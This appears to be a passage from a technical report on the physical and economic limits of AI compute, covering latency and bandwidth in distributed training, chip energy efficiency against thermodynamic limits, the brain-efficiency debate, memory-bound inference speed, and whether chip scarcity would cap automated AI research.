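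Data movement would become a bottleneck sooner. In training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, moving data would begin to take longer than the arithmetic, leaving expensive chips idle. The largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI expected runs to grow four to five times a year and reach the threshold in about three years.

Both figures were based on the training methods of the time. Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but beyond some size they bring diminishing returns, and there was little reliable research on how that size grows with the model. A study that appeared a few days before the analysis suggested that it grows faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Using the study's formula raised the efficiency threshold more than a hundredfold, from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The threshold is therefore much less firm than a law of physics, because it depends heavily on an uncertain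 estimate about training.

### Training across buildings and regions

Few places can supply enough electricity for the largest training runs, so companies have begun to spread them over several sites. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. For Llama 4, tensor and expert parallelism stayed within one zone of a building, pipeline parallelism ran between zones, and only data parallelism ran between buildings. Data parallelism tolerates delay well because a chip can send the gradients of one layer while it calculates those of the next.

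About 11% of the traffic crossed between buildings. Ninety-nine per cent of messages arrived within 40 microseconds inside a building and within 85 between buildings. Between buildings, unlike in a single hall, light's travel time accounts for much of the delay. The shortest delay that Li and colleagues list for buildings tens of kilometres apart is 50 microseconds, the time light takes to travel through 10 kilometres of fibre. Meta also plans for regions more than 200 kilometres apart, where the fibre alone adds a millisecond each way.

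Over longer distances, bandwidth is usually a bigger problem than delay. NVIDIA says delays between regions are often 20 milliseconds or more, which adds little to a training step that lasts several seconds. But the gradients of a model with 12 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take at least 38 seconds to pass through a link of 5 gigabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model with 671 billion parameters over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years with plain data parallelism.

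Spending more can increase the bandwidth between data centres, but it can't make signals travel faster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the United States already has a large amount of unused "dark" fibre in the ground. According to *Multicluster training*, Microsoft says that its network between AI data centres carries up to 400 terabits per second, and OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a 10-gigawatt training run technically feasible across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. A signal would take about 24 milliseconds to travel that distance.

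Another remedy is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites combine their changes into one update and continue from there. The first versions still made every site wait for the slowest. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that removes this wait. A central program merges the copies piece by piece as soon as enough sites have reported, while the others keep training and catch up later.

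Researchers used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method needed 236 times less bandwidth than keeping all the copies in step, and that the model did as well on standard language tests as one trained in a single data centre.

Looser coupling also helps when chips fail. Google simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 13 seconds. The chips spent 40% of their time on useful work when they ran as a single tightly coupled group, even with software that works around failures, and 86% when they were divided into 16 independent groups.

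Epoch AI assumed in its latency wall estimate that all chips follow one exact sequence of updates. Under DiLoCo, separate sites don't have to follow the same sequence, although each copy of the model still has its own.

### Answering a question

A trained model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In a model with 120 layers, the chips that share the matrices exchange data twice per layer, or 240 times per token. At 9 microseconds per exchange, communication takes 2.2 milliseconds per token, which alone would limit the model to about 460 tokens per second. If the same chips were 1,000 kilometres apart, each token would take at least 1.2 seconds. An operator can avoid this delay by keeping a complete copy of the model at every site, so that distance adds only one round trip between the user and the nearest copy. This works because different users' answers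 do not depend on one another.

### One agent spread over the Earth

The parts of a single agent do depend on one another. If a mind ran a million times faster than a human one and had parts on opposite sides of the Earth, a message between them would take 100 milliseconds, during which each part would do as much thinking as a person does in 28 hours. On that scale, a message and its reply would take 56 hours, while a one-way message would take 83 minutes across 1,000 kilometres and five seconds across a campus. Two parts would have to be within 20 metres of each other to reply as promptly as people in conversation, which is within about a fifth of a second on the same scale.

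These delays are tiny in wall-clock time. Signal delays would add only 200 seconds to a plan that needed 1,000 rounds of worldwide consultation. The speed of light would therefore barely slow such an agent in most of its dealings with people, factories or crops, but it would make acting as a single mind hard. When something happens in a few milliseconds, such as an attack on a computer network or a fault in a power grid, instructions from the other side of the world arrive too late, so the agent would have to let local parts decide.

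Those parts can then make conflicting decisions. Database engineers know this problem from the CAP theorem, which *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* adapts to training. When the connection between parts of a system fails or lags, the system must either wait or let the parts disagree for a while. If an agent has one budget and offices in Singapore and New York, for example, each office could check with the other before spending, which takes a round trip every time. The agent could instead divide the budget in advance, but one office may run out while the other has money left. Or both could spend freely and reconcile their spending later, at the risk of spending the same money twice.

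DiLoCo takes the last approach, which works in that case because combining the changes from separately trained copies still gives a good model. Even this could be slow for a mind running at a million times human speed. Sending 12 billion parameters over a 5-gigabit link takes 38 seconds, in which such a mind would do more than a year of human thinking, and the copies could diverge widely in the meantime. Over a 400-terabit network, the transfer would take half a millisecond, and light delay would again make up most of the total delay.

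Actions are harder to merge than parameters. If one office has sold a factory and the other has promised the factory's output to a customer, the two decisions can't be averaged. The agent would need to decide in advance which part can make which decisions, and a part facing a case the rules don't cover must either wait to hear from the others or risk contradicting them.

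## How far are today's chips and human brains from the limits?

Present AI chips fall short of every physical limit, by factors ranging from thousands to more than 10³⁰. One example is Rubin, the processor that NVIDIA began shipping for AI data centres in 2026. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), it has 336 billion transistors, a clock that ticks 2.38 billion times per second, and a maximum power of 1,800 or 2,300 watts, depending on the setting.

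NVIDIA rates the chip at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. It is twice as fast with 4-bit numbers and about a quarter as fast with 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 4-bit numbers, but the chip approaches that rate only when it can skip many zeros. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers are sceptical of that figure.

One FLOP involves many elementary steps, so a comparison with physics should count changes of single bits. In practical chips about 10% of the transistors switch on each tick. For Rubin that makes roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ switches per second, which the table treats as changes of one bit each:

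| Measure | Rubin | Limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit changes per second per kilogram | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ (Lloyd's ultimate laptop) | 2 × 10³² |
| | | 10⁴⁰ (Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter) | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Heat per bit change | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 3 × 10⁻²¹ J (Landauer's principle, for an erasure) | 10,000 |
| Time per bit change | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ s | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ s (Margolus–Levitin bound, for the energy of one switch) | 70 million |
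| | | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ s (conjectured for erasure at room temperature) | 17,000 |

Bremermann's limit is within a factor of three of the ultimate laptop's rate. The first two rows use the mass of a whole rack, which holds 72 chips and weighs about 4,000 pounds, according to Hashrate Index. Most of that mass is metal and coolant. Counting only the few grams of silicon in each chip would shrink the margin by about four orders of magnitude, but this hardly matters. The heat row matters much more, because data centres are built to a power budget rather than a weight budget.

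Heat also limits clock rates. Rubin's higher power setting raises the rack's consumption by 20% but its performance by much less. NVIDIA raised the clock rate by only 25% from Blackwell, the previous generation, to Rubin, while 4-bit throughput rose 3.5-fold, mostly because Rubin has more and wider arithmetic units. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) mentions a record clock rate of 8.4 GHz, which required cooling with liquid nitrogen and is only 3.5 times Rubin's rate.

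### From erased bits to arithmetic

Landauer's principle limits erasures per joule, and turning that into a limit on arithmetic requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the conversion for 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two numbers, or 16 bits, and puts out one number, or 8 bits, so it loses 8 bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, which Forethought rounds to 10 in total. At room temperature a joule pays for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures, and therefore for

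3 × 10²⁰ / 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Forethought estimated that the chips of 2025 performed about 10¹³ FLOP/J, roughly three million times below the limit. That was slightly high, since Rubin performs about 8 × 10¹² FLOP/J with 8-bit numbers at its higher power setting, about four million times below the limit. Each switch in Rubin releases about 10,000 times Landauer's minimum energy, and each operation takes around 4,600 switches, whereas Forethought's limit allows ten erasures per operation.

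The figure of ten is a convention. Demaine and colleagues point out that a processor might erase as much as one bit per gate or as little as the contents of the register it overwrites. For a server chip of their time, that was between 4.3 billion and 64 bits per computation. Better algorithms can also reduce the number. One standard method of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of V places erases a number of bits that grows roughly as V³. Demaine and colleagues describe a partly reversible version that needs about as much time and memory but erases only about V² bits, or around a thousand times fewer for a thousand places.

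The same arithmetic gives a ceiling for a data centre that uses one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces:

| Basis | 8-bit FLOP per second at 1 GW |
|---|---|
| Supermicro's design for Rubin | 4 × 10²¹ |
| NVIDIA's design for Rubin | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Forethought's 10¹³ FLOP/J | 10²² |
| Landauer's principle, 10 erasures per operation | 3 × 10²⁸ |

The two Rubin designs allow different amounts of power per chip. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* fits 1,152 chips into 5 megawatts, or about 4,300 watts each, including cooling, networks and other processors. NVIDIA fits 40,000 into 100 megawatts, or 2,500 watts each. That is hardly more than a chip's own maximum, so the chips probably can't all run at their rated speed at once.

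### Why chips will stop earlier

Nobody expects ordinary chips to get near Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated where CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, will stop. They began with what present chips spend their energy on. In femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules), typical costs are:

| Task | Energy |
|---|---|
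| One operation on 16-bit numbers | 150 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1,000–10,000 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5,000 |

Moving a 16-bit number across the chip takes 64 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it, and fetching it from main memory takes more than 500 times as much. Chips remain usable because they are designed to reuse each number many times after fetching it.

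The energy goes into charging the wires, and the amount needed is proportional to their length and to the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors help by shortening the wires, but the charge that a centimetre of wire holds at a given voltage has hardly changed since 2007. Lowering the voltage would save more energy. Today's chips use about 0.7 volts, and in theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts. But at such low voltages, a transistor that is off still lets through about a quarter as much current as one that is on, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings.

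The transistors themselves also need more energy than Landauer's minimum. A chip has to store each bit with perhaps ten to a hundred times that minimum to keep thermal noise from flipping it, and a conventional chip turns nearly all of that energy into heat at the next switch. Even a bare 4-bit multiplier switches about 30 transistors per operation, and control circuits could raise that number to 3,000.

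Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a plausible range and drew random combinations. The typical result was a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule for 16-bit numbers. That was 207 times the efficiency of the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip at the time. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the room for improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

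The estimate leaves out reversible and analogue circuits, light-based connections, and designs that compute inside the memory, any of which might do better. But it is optimistic in counting only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, so a program that often fetches data from memory would reach its limit sooner.

Progress since then has been modest by this measure. Rubin performs between 1.7 and 2.2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, depending on the power setting, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. That leaves a factor of 130 to 170. With 4-bit numbers it performs 15 to 19 trillion, which is 240 to 310 times below the estimated maximum. (The better figure in each pair assumes that the chip keeps its full rated speed at 1,800 watts.)

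This was partly NVIDIA's choice. It doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but left the 16-bit units unchanged, because it expects AI work to move to shorter numbers. Shortening numbers has been an easy way to do more operations per joule, but going from 16 bits to 4 has used up most of the possible gain, since only two more halvings would reduce a number to a single bit.

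Operations per joule also understate progress. NVIDIA says that Rubin generates up to ten times as much text per megawatt as Blackwell, although its 4-bit arithmetic is only about 1.5 to 2.7 times as efficient. If so, most of the gain must come from moving data more efficiently and keeping the arithmetic units busy. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA now considers text per watt more important than raw FLOP.

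The CMOS limit also sets a minimum price for computing. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years, so its efficiency mattered little to the buyer. But however cheap chips become, they will still need electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the largest training run possible under Epoch AI's latency wall, 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, would need about $400 billion of electricity at the H100's 16-bit efficiency and $2 billion at the estimated CMOS limit.

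### Room for improvement in software, chips and factories

Forethought combined the limit on chips with estimates for software and chip production. It measured all three in *effective compute*, the amount of computing needed to get the same results with today's methods.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² | AI training is 10⁵ times less efficient than human learning, which is itself 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times below the best possible |
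| Chip technology | 10² for CMOS, 10⁶ near Landauer's limit | An 8-bit operation erases 10 bits |
| Chip production | 10⁵ on Earth, 10¹⁴ with all the Sun's output | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold, and solar power expands energy supply 3,000-fold |

Multiplied together, these allow a factor of about 10²³ with energy captured on Earth and 10³² with all the energy of the Sun.

The software estimate contributes half of the 23 orders of magnitude and has the weakest basis. Forethought assumed that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP and that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. The second number was a guess, made before the model existed and based on the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Dividing the second number by the first gives the factor of 10⁵, but only if each of the model's operations was as useful as one of the brain's. A model that learns far more than any one person is less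 wasteful than the ratio suggests. The comparison also favors the brain, which evolution had already shaped before the person learned anything.

The remaining four to ten orders of magnitude depend on a judgement about how much better both the data and the algorithms could be than a person's. Some improvement seems plausible, but no law of physics sets the minimum number of operations that learning requires. The software figure is therefore a forecast about future inventions, whereas the chip figure at least starts from a physical constant.

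The estimate for chip production has a different weakness. If it starts from the world's total energy use, about 20 terawatts, 3,000 times that is about a third of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Ordinary solar panels could not supply that much even if they covered the whole planet. The estimate also leaves out how long a growing robot industry would take to build the panels and factories.

Most of this room for improvement is in throughput. More chips and more operations per joule let an operator run a larger model or more copies of one, but they don't shorten a chain of dependent steps. Better software might shorten the chain by reaching the same answer in fewer steps.

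### Is the brain near its own limits?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a hundredth of what a Rubin chip uses. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, and Rubin's clock is roughly ten million times faster. The brain's fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, and light in optical fibre travels two million times faster.

The brain compensates by doing many things at once. It has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse is active once every two seconds on average, and each activation does the work of one to ten arithmetic operations, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹³ per joule. Rubin's energy efficiency in 8-bit arithmetic is now within or close to that range, although counting a synapse's work in FLOP is very rough.

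These synapse figures come from Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay arguing that the brain is close to the practical limits of physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier estimated that the brain was about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. The dispute matters for forecasts of AI because the closer the brain is to the limit, the less room an AI that matched it would have to improve its hardware.

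Cannell estimated the minimum energy needed for the brain's wiring and synapses. He modelled a wire as a row of sections about a nanometre long, each of which needs enough energy to pass on a bit despite thermal noise. The total is 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is about what the wires in real chips use. The brain has around a million kilometres of fibres, each carrying perhaps 10 bits per second, so its wiring would need 0.1 to 1 watt. He calculated that an analogue multiplication at 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles, so the synapses would need another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain actually uses 10 watts by his estimate, so it could not become much more than ten times as energy-efficient without shrinking.

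The reply *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) objects that physics requires neither energy loss. A machine needs extra energy to hold a bit reliably, but it can in principle recover most of that energy afterwards. It can also multiply digitally, and by the reply's calculation, erasing both 8-bit inputs would then take at most 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue synapse. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

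Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. But his limit on wires seems to fail for conventional electronics too. Steven Byrnes's *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) explains that a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a readable bit down a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Energy grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires use nearly six orders of magnitude more energy than they need.

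Closing that gap would take billions of microscopic voltage converters or a new kind of switch. Researchers have demonstrated some candidates in the laboratory, but Byrnes wasn't "particularly holding [his] breath" for commercial chips. He also rejected the idea that a wire is a row of separate bits. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises gradually, it rises along the whole wire, so nothing has to be copied from one point to the next.

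A commenter tested the limit against a commercial coaxial cable. By Shannon's formula, 100 metres of the cable can carry about 160 billion bits per second while losing 0.9 watts, or about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is nearly 200 times below Cannell's lowest figure. The cable is far too thick to put on a chip, so the example refutes the limit as a general law about wires but doesn't show what is practical at small sizes. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organized a prize for checking Cannell's claims, wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) that the debate had made him much more sceptical of them.

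Cannell's engineering forecast has held up better than his physics. He expected the energy efficiency of conventional chips to improve by only another one or two orders of magnitude, close to the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues calculated using a different method.

Operations per joule may also be the wrong unit. Birds fly efficiently, but an airliner crosses the Atlantic much faster, and its passengers can afford the fuel. Energy is much easier to get for a company with a power line than for an animal that has to find its food. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a brain's 20 watts for a year would cost about $18. A machine fifty times less efficient would draw a kilowatt and cost less than $900 a year, far below a person's wages in a rich country. Cannell thought that about a kilowatt per artificial mind would be affordable.

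### Running a brain-like machine faster

If Cannell is right that no conventional machine can do a brain's work at a brain's speed on less than 10 watts, that limits the energy per thought, but a machine with more power can still think faster. By his figures, a machine running a thousand times faster than a brain would use 10 kilowatts, and one running a million times faster would use 10 megawatts. A gigawatt could therefore run 100 million such minds at human speed, 100,000 at a thousand times human speed, or 100 at a million times human speed.

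Cooling makes the last option much harder. The fastest nerve signals cross 10 centimetres of brain in about a millisecond. A machine running a thousand times faster has a microsecond for the same step, in which light travels 200 metres through fibre. Its 10 kilowatts of chips could therefore be spread across a large hall, and signals between them would take no longer, relative to the machine's speed, than signals in a brain. At a million times human speed, light has only a nanosecond and covers 20 centimetres, so all 10 megawatts of chips would have to fit into a box about that size. Cannell calculated that, without exceptional cooling, a brain-sized machine giving off that much heat would be hotter than the surface of the Sun.

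Cannell also concluded that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain with the same clock rate. He reasoned that people recognize a scene within a second or less, which allows only a dozen to a hundred steps of about 10 milliseconds each, so few steps could be removed. This may be true of vision, but it doesn't rule out shorter methods for tasks such as multiplying large numbers, which he conceded brains do badly. Even without shorter methods, an artificial brain with a faster clock than a human brain's could be far quicker than a person.

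Today's chips are badly suited to running brain-sized networks because they keep memory and arithmetic apart. Cannell estimated that a brain stores about 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes). In 2022 he noted that a single graphics chip could match the brain's arithmetic but held less than a thousandth of its memory. Storing one brain-sized network would therefore take about 1,000 chips, which could run 1,000 copies of it at brain speed but could not run one copy 1,000 times faster.

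Six racks of Rubin chips have enough memory to hold such a network, but each chip needs about 13 milliseconds to read its 288 gigabytes, even at its peak rate of 22 terabytes per second. If every step of thought used every stored number, the machine could take only about 76 steps per second, roughly the pace of the brain's 10-millisecond steps.

### How fast models write

The same bottleneck slows language models. Large models typically generate between a few dozen and a few hundred tokens per second for each user. NVIDIA's charts for Rubin systems, included in a data sheet from the hardware supplier PNY, also cover speeds up to several hundred. At 200 tokens per second, a model produces about 150 words per second, roughly 60 times as fast as a person speaks, but Rubin's clock ticks about 12 million times per token.

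Most of those ticks go to moving data. To write one token, the chips must read every parameter that the model uses for it, and they cannot begin the next token until they have chosen this one. For a single chip that holds the whole model,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, stored at 4 bits each, has to read 50 gigabytes from memory for each token. This limits a Rubin chip to 440 tokens per second. The chip could do the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, for 175,000 tokens per second, so memory is about 400 times more restrictive than arithmetic in this example. NVIDIA also describes text generation as limited by the memory system. Long conversations slow generation further, because the model also has to read the data it stored about the earlier text.

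Operators use the idle arithmetic capacity by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to hundreds of conversations, which multiplies throughput but doesn't speed up any single answer. Reading a prompt is faster than writing a reply for a similar reason. All the words of the prompt are available at the start, so the chip can process them together.

An operator can speed up a single answer by splitting the model across more chips, so that each has less to read. The 72 chips of a Rubin rack could together read those 50 gigabytes more than 30,000 times per second. But the chips must also exchange results twice in every layer, and in the earlier example of a 120-layer model, the delays from these exchanges alone limit the speed to about 460 tokens per second. Rubin shortens these delays with a new way for a chip to detect when data from another chip has arrived.

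Designers can also keep the parameters in fast memory on the processor, as Groq's chips do. Each chip has little of this memory, so a large model needs many chips. Another method is *speculative decoding*, in which a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model generates several tokens per reading of its parameters when the predictions are right, but it has to discard a wrong prediction and everything after it, then continue from that point.

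## How much must AI research wait for its own computer experiments?

A language model can already write about 60 times as fast as a person speaks, so a model that did AI research could suggest improvements far faster than any human team. But most suggestions would still need to be tested, usually by training a model. For example, reasoning can make a new way of ordering the training text look promising, but to find out whether it works, researchers train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them.

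Such experiments need chips, which are scarce. They also take time, because a training run is a long chain of dependent steps. Training a small model with 10 billion parameters, at 20 tokens of text per parameter and 4 million tokens per batch, takes 50,000 steps, or about 14 hours at one second per step. For a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person, that is like waiting a month. Extra chips can shorten each step until network delays dominate. After that, they only let the laboratory run more experiments side by side.

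### A ceiling set by scarce chips

Economists use a *production function* to describe how output depends on inputs. A common one, applied to AI research, is

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

L is the amount of work AI researchers do, K is the number of chips, and Y is the pace at which AI software improves. All three are multiples of their present values. The weight α sets how much each input matters, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the formula adds the inputs, and enough researchers could make up for having no chips. If ρ is negative, researchers without chips achieve nothing.

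Now hold the chips at K = 1 and let L grow. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so the researchers' term disappears and leaves

highest possible Y = (1 − α)^(1/ρ).

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, this is 2⁵ = 32, so even an unlimited number of researchers could not make software improve more than 32 times as fast as today. At ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law for a job in which half of the work speeds up. The table shows how quickly the pace approaches the ceiling when α is 0.5:

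| ρ | 10× the researchers | 1,000× | 100,000× | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | 316× | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). These would put the ceiling somewhere between 2 and 100. Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to about −0.4. Epoch AI used this estimate to argue that AI could not keep improving its own software for long without more chips.

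A ceiling on the pace does not limit total progress. A laboratory at the 32-fold ceiling would still make as much progress each day as one makes in a month today. Sceptics reply that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement needs more experiments than the last, and with a fixed stock of chips the pace falls again.

### Is the ceiling high?

Forethought accepts the formula as a rough guide but thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that the industrial estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent methods that make better use of an input that has become plentiful. Forethought adds that fast-thinking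 AI researchers might reorganize their work within days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since finding a better way to do AI research may itself take experiments.

The industrial estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, but AI systems doing research could become smarter and faster as well. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight human AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence for that figure, but it is easy to believe that having better workers differs in kind from having more of them.

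Forethought's most substantial argument concerns K. Researchers learn from experiments rather than from chips themselves. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments would grow during a period of rapid software progress even if nobody built another chip.

The usual objection is that researchers can learn much about large models only from large experiments. If an informative experiment has to use, say, 1% of a laboratory's chips, the laboratory can never run more than 100 at once, however efficient its algorithms become. Forethought answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller runs. It adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments those chips can run has fallen over ten years. If near-frontier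 experiments had been the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed.

One commenter on a related essay, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced tool use or reasoning models, because such small models are too weak to show whether those methods work. Another suggested that bigger machines had made some of the new algorithms possible. On that view, the past decade can't show that small experiments are enough, because the largest experiments kept growing throughout.

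The essay suggested that a company could get round this problem by aiming for a smaller final model, of about 10²⁵ FLOP, and running many experiments near that size. The final model would use about 1,000 times less training computation, a loss the essay equated with a little over four years of progress in algorithms. This would be worthwhile if AI researchers could make up those four years quickly, so the approach works best if the speed-up is already large.

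Forethought also finds low ceilings implausible. They would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up software progress even tenfold, although they could design better experiments, shrink them and stop unpromising ones early. But this is a judgement about how high the ceiling is, which is the point in dispute. Forethought concedes that a sceptic could maintain that the ceiling is low.

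Overall, it estimated a 10–40% chance that AI software could improve enough within a year to multiply effective compute by 100,000 without new hardware. It predicted that a ρ between −0.2 and 0 would make little difference until AI did more than about 1,000 times as much research work as people. The table supports this at ten times the labour, but at 1,000 times the labour, the pace is already three times as fast with ρ = 0 as with ρ = −0.2.

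### Dividing the work among many researchers

Buying chips would raise the ceiling in the production function, but Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argued in July 2026 that research could face another limit even if the numbers of researchers and chips grew together. A company that doubles everything in a factory can make at least twice as many robots, but if it doubles everything in a laboratory, the second half may only rediscover what the first half has found, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. Extra effort helps only if someone can divide the problem into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time and combine the results.

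Trammell calls the means of doing this *parallelization technology*. Examples are an accurate simulator of a production line and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. In his model,

effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, the amount that the technology can absorb).

If a laboratory's tools can keep 10,000 agents usefully busy, a million agents achieve no more than 10,000 until the tools improve. Better tools are themselves a product of research, so what matters is how fast they improve once AI does all the research:

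| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input grows | It keeps accelerating, as the usual models predict |
| Faster than technology in general but slower than research input | It keeps accelerating, but more gradually |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may become faster but does not keep accelerating |

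Trammell thinks that tools have usually kept pace with the number of researchers because that number grew slowly. Automation could break that pattern by multiplying researchers very quickly. It would also make them easier to coordinate, because copies of one model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But the copies also share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually.

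The argument leaves open which row of the table describes AI research, and Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as improving the training efficiency of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The experimenters would look for the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate one another's work, then test how far that point moves with better coordination tools. Fixing the period helps separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem. But NanoGPT takes little compute to train, so researchers would learn more about coordination than about the effect of a shortage of chips for large experiments.

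### A company with a week to work

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tests intuitions about the ceiling with three imaginary companies. All three have the same total amount of computing, 10 million years of work by one H100 chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
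| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | The usual mix | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years per researcher-year | 650,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp stands for a real company with 10 million chips, whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. They have plenty of time to plan each experiment but very little computing power to run it.

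Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. The essay's author guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total in at most a tenth of its year. If losing labour hurts that much, gaining it should help similarly, so the author expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of about 20 times. The headcounts allow for duplicated work. The author assumes that growing from 800 to 4,000 employees multiplies useful labour by about three, and that growing from 4,000 to 200,000 does the same.

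The two steps may still differ. A week is hardly enough time for people to start a project, while a year usually is. NormalCorp may also have balanced its staff and chips. A wheat field with a hundredth of its usual water yields much less, but a hundred times the usual water hardly increases the harvest.

The production function shows how much such a balance matters. Assume that labour is measured in researcher-years, regardless of quality, that NormalCorp's inputs are 1, and that α is 0.5. With ρ = −0.2, SlowCorp makes 1/34 of NormalCorp's progress, while AutomatedCorp makes 12 times as much. With ρ = −0.4, AutomatedCorp's gain falls to about 5 times. Someone who believes in a low ceiling can therefore agree that SlowCorp would make very little progress and still expect a modest gain from automation.

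But that view assumes that today's companies happen to be near the balance point. The author doubts this, because the computing used in AI research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2025 without an obvious break in progress. The author also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. They would see NormalCorp as a dramatically automated company, and could conclude by the same reasoning that it would hardly outperform their own. This is a good reason not to assume that the present ratio is special, but it doesn't establish where the ceiling is.

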